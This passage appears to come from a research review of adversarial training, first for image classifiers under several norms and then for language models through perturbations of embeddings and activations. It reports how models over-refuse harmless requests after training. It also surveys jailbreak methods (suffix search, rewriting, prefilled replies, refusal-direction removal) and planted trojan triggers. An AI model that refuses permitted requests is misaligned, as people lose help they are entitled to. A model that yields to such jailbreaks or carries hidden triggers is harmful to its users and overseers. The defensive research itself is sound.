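- An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reverse the average of the weak features but can hardly move the strong one.

Suppose the classifier receives an input whose strong feature is 1 and whose weak features average about −0.05. The true label could be 1, with an ℓ∞ attacker, or −1, with an ℓ1 attacker. Both cases produce the same distribution of inputs, so a classifier that labels one correctly mislabels the other. Its accuracy against both attacks therefore cannot exceed 50%, although it could be almost perfect against either alone.

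An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can also reverse the strong feature, but it can shift each weak feature by only 0.02 if it spreads the change evenly across them. The classifier most robust to this attacker therefore relies on the weak features, and the ℓ∞ attacker can reduce that classifier's accuracy to almost zero. The effect is less extreme on real images, where the ℓ2-trained network of Araujo and colleagues kept 37% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, so many of the features it used must withstand both attacks.

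### Training on several norms at once

Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks alike. It cannot exceed the lowest of the three separate accuracies. Researchers have tried several ways to raise it:

- **MAX** runs all three attacks on each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.
- **AVG** runs all three and averages their losses.
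- **MSD** runs one attack, but at every step it tries a move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.
- **SAT** picks one norm at random for each batch.
- **E-AT** alternates between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

MAX and AVG take about three times as much computation as training on a single norm, and MSD takes about twice as much. SAT and E-AT add almost no computation.

RAMP, Jiang and Singh's method, trains on the worse of two attacks, usually ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It also penalises differences between the network's predictions under the two attacks, but only on images the network still classifies correctly under the first attack. This discourages the network from losing robustness to one norm while it gains robustness to the other. RAMP also computes an ordinary training update and mixes it into the adversarial one in layers where the two point in broadly the same direction.

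The table gives results for ResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | ℓ2 at 0.5 | ℓ1 at 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
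| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

RAMP beats MAX by 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs, and with a weaker penalty the two methods tie. The larger difference is between methods that train on the worst attack and methods that average over attacks or sample them. In every row, the union accuracy is within 2 points of the ℓ∞ accuracy, so ℓ∞ attacks are the main limit on it. Training on the extra norms lowers ℓ2 robustness only slightly, to between 65.8% and 68.4%, compared with the 71.6% that Rice and colleagues got from ℓ2 training alone with a similar network.

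An ℓ2-trained network was nevertheless the worst starting point for adding robustness to the other norms when Jiang and Singh fine-tuned ResNet-18s with RAMP. The ℓ∞-trained network reached a union accuracy of 42.9%, the ℓ1-trained one 41.5% and the ℓ2-trained one 39.4%. The ℓ2-trained network kept the highest ℓ2 accuracy, at 69.1%, but had the lowest ℓ∞ and ℓ1 accuracies.

Larger networks do better. Fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 gave a union accuracy of 53.3% with RAMP and 51.6% with E-AT. With a small transformer on ImageNet, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 29.1% and E-AT 23.4%, at ℓ1 radius 255, ℓ2 radius 2 and ℓ∞ radius 4/255. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks alone was 50.2% in that setting, so high ℓ2 accuracy is weak evidence of high union accuracy.

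Two newer papers report further gains. *S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, and reports the best union accuracy so far at two sets of radii on CIFAR-10. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each input. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 35.84%.

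## Does the method work on the internal activations of language models?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get round this training with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model comply. Several groups have therefore adapted adversarial training to language models by perturbing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of the text itself. This often makes jailbreaks less successful, but robustness to perturbations within a ball around the activations guarantees little against real prompts, because most attacks seem to fall outside the ball.

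### Why text has no small step

An attacker can change a pixel's colour value by 1/255, but can change a token only by replacing it. A single replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a prompt has no surrounding ball of almost identical prompts. Gradient steps don't work on the text either, because they lead to points that match no token.

The alternative is to search through combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. R2D2, an earlier defence, used a suffix search during training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,570 forward and backward passes for each of R2D2's adversarial examples, compared with 20 for their own method.

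Their method relies on language models converting tokens into continuous values. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds to a running vector, known as the residual stream, at every token position. An ℓ2 ball and PGD can be applied to these vectors, as they can to pixels.

### The objective

Let f be the part of the model before the point of attack and g the rest, so that f(x) contains the activations for prompt x. Latent adversarial training solves

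min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ].

| Part of the objective | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input to perturb | pixel values | token embeddings, or activations at a chosen layer |
| Correct output y | a label | a desired reply, such as a refusal |
| Loss L | cross-entropy on the label | usually cross-entropy on the tokens of the reply |
| Radius ε | a length on the fixed pixel scale | a length in the model's own units |

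The last row causes a difficulty that doesn't arise with images. The parameters θ also determine f, so training can move the centre of the ball and change the scale of the activations. If the activations grew tenfold and the next layer divided them by ten, the model would behave the same on clean text, but the ball would be a tenth as large relative to the activations.

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which only makes the desired reply unlikely. Such an attack could end in gibberish, which is harmless. A targeted attack instead pushes the model towards a particular harmful reply r and away from the refusal c, by minimising

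−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c)),

with both probabilities computed from the perturbed activations. The training step then minimises the same expression with r and c swapped, plus a loss on ordinary conversations that keeps the model useful.

### Which studies used an ℓ2 bound?

Others had perturbed embeddings and hidden layers before, but three studies from 2024 established the approach for current language models. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues) used untargeted attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues used targeted attacks on the embeddings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues) used targeted attacks on several layers at once.

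| Study | Main chat models | Where it perturbs | Norm | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | layer 4 of 32 | general ℓp, with p unspecified | several values |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | five models, 2 to 7 billion parameters | every token embedding | ℓ2 | 0.05 to 0.3 times the average embedding size |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | ℓ2 at each layer | chosen by search, no value given |

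Only the last two studies clearly used ℓ2. Sheshadri and colleagues say their ℓ2 attack follows Casper's earlier work, which suggests that Casper's work also used ℓ2. Xhonneux and colleagues take steps along the sign of the gradient, as in an ℓ∞ attack, but keep each token's perturbation within an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. Because this limit applies to each token separately, the perturbation of a 100-token prompt can have a total ℓ2 norm of 10ε. For the two smallest models, the paper gives ε as 0.1 in the main text and 0.3 in the appendix.

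*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reimplemented the method with an ℓ2 limit of 6.0 on perturbations at the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, using 16 PGD steps.

### Unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues hoped that training a model against attacks on its activations would protect it from failures its developers had not thought of, though they did not expect anyone to attack the activations directly. To test this, they planted trojans (hidden responses to particular triggers), then trained on clean data and checked whether the trojans survived.

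The gains from latent training were clearest on images. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 tested on 18 unfamiliar attacks, latent training improved the area under the trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy by 68% more than input-space training did. For a text classifier perturbed at layer 3 of 24, the advantage was only 1.1%.

In Llama-2, latent training removed trojans better than embedding-space training on one dataset and worse on another, although the trojans were the same. In some settings, latent, embedding-space and even random perturbations strengthened the trojans. Casper and colleagues also found the perturbation radius hard to interpret and had no principled way to choose it.

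Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with targeted attacks. They took five models that produced harmful text when a secret trigger appeared, and trained them without knowing the trigger. In one model, the average safety score with the trigger present was −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after preference training with latent attacks. But the attack used examples of harmful text, so the researchers knew the type of failure in advance.

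Latent attacks were less successful at removing knowledge. One standard method reduced a model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding latent attacks reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But after at most 20 further updates on two examples, the score rose to 63.0% with the standard method alone and 55.4% with latent attacks added. The latent attacks had made the knowledge harder to recover but had not removed most of it.

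### Jailbreaks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded before and after embedding-space training.

| Model | Suffix search | Rewriting by another language model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% |
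| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% |

Training against embedding perturbations protected models well against suffix attacks, even though the training included no suffixes. The same kind of fine-tuning without perturbations gave almost no protection. Protection against rewriting attacks varied widely between models.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined embedding and latent attacks. Their results for Llama-3-8B include a useful control, a model given refusal training without attacks.

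| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Suffix search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement in every row except rewriting. The absolute figures depend heavily on the automatic grader. With a different grader, rewriting succeeded against the original model 54.0% of the time instead of 8.9%. In a separate comparison, training against untargeted latent attacks gave similar protection in most tests, but much less against attacks that add a suffix or supply the start of the reply.

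Independent tests have been less favourable. *MixAT* (2025) found that rewriting attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the released embedding-trained Zephyr model, compared with the 10% reported by Xhonneux and colleagues. It also reports that retraining Llama-3-8B with the public code for latent training did not reproduce the released model's robustness. In the next table, an attack counts as successful if any of seven methods works. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that sound risky.

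| Llama-3-8B | Any attack succeeds | XSTest requests answered | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 98.0% | 49.1% |
| Embedding training | 82.5% | 48.4% | 50.9% |
| Latent training, released model | 40.0% | 63.6% | 42.7% |
| Latent training, repeated | 67.5% | 84.4% | 33.5% |
| MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | 50.1% |

The repeated run was less robust but refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the difference may come from a different balance between robustness and answering harmless requests. Each robustness figure is based on only 40 requests.

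MixAT centres half of its ℓ2 balls on persuasive paraphrases of the harmful requests and the rest on the plain requests. When Llama-3 was trained on paraphrases alone, at least one attack succeeded on 70% of requests. Using paraphrases and embedding balls separately reduced this to 37.5%, and centring the balls on the paraphrases reduced it to 25%.

### Do real attacks stay inside the ball?

Suppose a model replies safely for every set of activations within ε of f(x). This makes it safe on an attacked prompt x′ if

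‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ε.

This distance isn't defined for a suffix attack, because the suffix adds token positions to the prompt. Models such as Llama compute the activations at each position only from that token and earlier ones, so a suffix leaves the activations of the original request unchanged. It acts only through later positions, most of which are new. The fall in the success rate of suffix attacks must therefore come from generalisation beyond the ball, as it does for CIFAR-10 test images far from any training image.

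Replacing a token keeps the number of positions the same but usually moves the embedding too far. Two embeddings of average length are within 0.1 times that length of each other only if the angle between them is below 6°. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in the very small model BERT-tiny to its nearest neighbour. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.030, at least fifteen times the perturbation radii in that study. The ℓ2 distance is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance, so an ℓ2 ball of the same radius would contain no other token either.

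Larger models show a similar pattern. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some tokens are close in ℓ2 distance, such as the same word with and without a leading space, but most token replacements were larger than its certified radius. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), a one-step attack of size 0.1 changed the embeddings substantially, but the original token was still the nearest at every position.

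The method is more promising at deeper layers, where prompts with different wording may have similar activations. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) report that different jailbreaks all work by removing one direction, the refusal feature, from the residual stream. If r is a unit vector in that direction, removing it changes an activation h to h − (h·r)r, which moves h by a distance of |h·r|. If h·r = 4, a perturbation limit of 5 at that position allows the change, but a limit of 3 does not. If the limit applies to the whole prompt, making the same change at 100 positions requires a limit of at least √100 × 4 = 40.

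A direct test would compare |h·r| under real jailbreaks with the training radius. None of the three main studies compares its radius with how far real attacks move the activations. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) comes closer by plotting layer 14 activations in two dimensions. With 60 prompts of each type, jailbreaks appeared between harmful and harmless prompts, but with 500 they clustered on the harmful side. Such plots distort distances, so we cannot use them to determine whether jailbreaks fall within a given radius.

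Casper and colleagues point out that the ℓ2 ball also contains activations that no prompt can produce. Training may therefore make the model robust to these activations but not to some that prompts can produce.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why the method still helps. It proves a bound on the error under prompt attacks, and the bound falls as the embedding radius grows. The proof covers simplified linear transformers, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for real models. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size would give with only four models, and all the models were variants of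 Gemma.

### Ordinary prompts that the training missed

Many successful jailbreaks are ordinary sentences, such as a request in the past tense or in another language. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that a small set of training prompts covers too little of natural language, no matter how well the model resists perturbations around each one. They used a diffusion language model to generate natural prompts likely to lead to a given harmful reply.

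The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests.

| Training | Suffix search | Many random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embedding perturbations | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent perturbations | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with added suffixes | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
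| Generated prompts alone | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Generated prompts and embedding perturbations | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The embedding- and latent-trained models withstand most of the older attacks but fail on nearly all the generated prompts. Models trained on generated prompts handle those better but are weaker against the older attacks, and combining the two approaches works best overall. Generated images gave a similar gain on CIFAR-10. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since the strongest test attack uses the same kind of generator that produced the method's training data.

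A larger radius would not solve the problem by itself. Hu and colleagues removed the radius limit for both their method and the embedding-trained baseline, so only the number of attack steps restricted the perturbation. The baseline still failed on 88% of the generated prompts. No useful model could be robust to every perturbation of unlimited size, because such a perturbation can turn one prompt into any other. Xhonneux and colleagues confirmed that unlimited embedding attacks break all their trained models.

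### Refusals and general ability

For language models, the main drawback is that they refuse more harmless requests. After embedding-space training, Phi-3-mini answered 65% of simple harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, down from 97.5%. Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions in chat format, up from none before training. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that trained models sometimes refused a request phrased as a command but accepted it as a polite question, whether or not it was harmful.

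*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In Llama-3-8B, latent-space adversarial training separated the activations of harmful and harmless requests more clearly, but it moved the activations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless requests that sound suspicious.

Standard knowledge tests usually show a smaller drop in performance. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Such tests often run without the chat format that triggers refusals, so they can miss much of the drop.

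### Where the method stands now

Recent work has mostly tried to make the approach more efficient or give it better training examples. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to reduce the computation, and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies targeted latent attacks to statements about personality instead of harmful requests. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a related defence more strictly by training new attackers against each combination of model and defence.

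The comparisons above and in *MixAT* cover models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they give little direct evidence about the strongest current systems. Robustness is also harder to measure for text than for images. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to check that a model is robust to text jailbreaks, because finding the worst prompt is a hard search problem.
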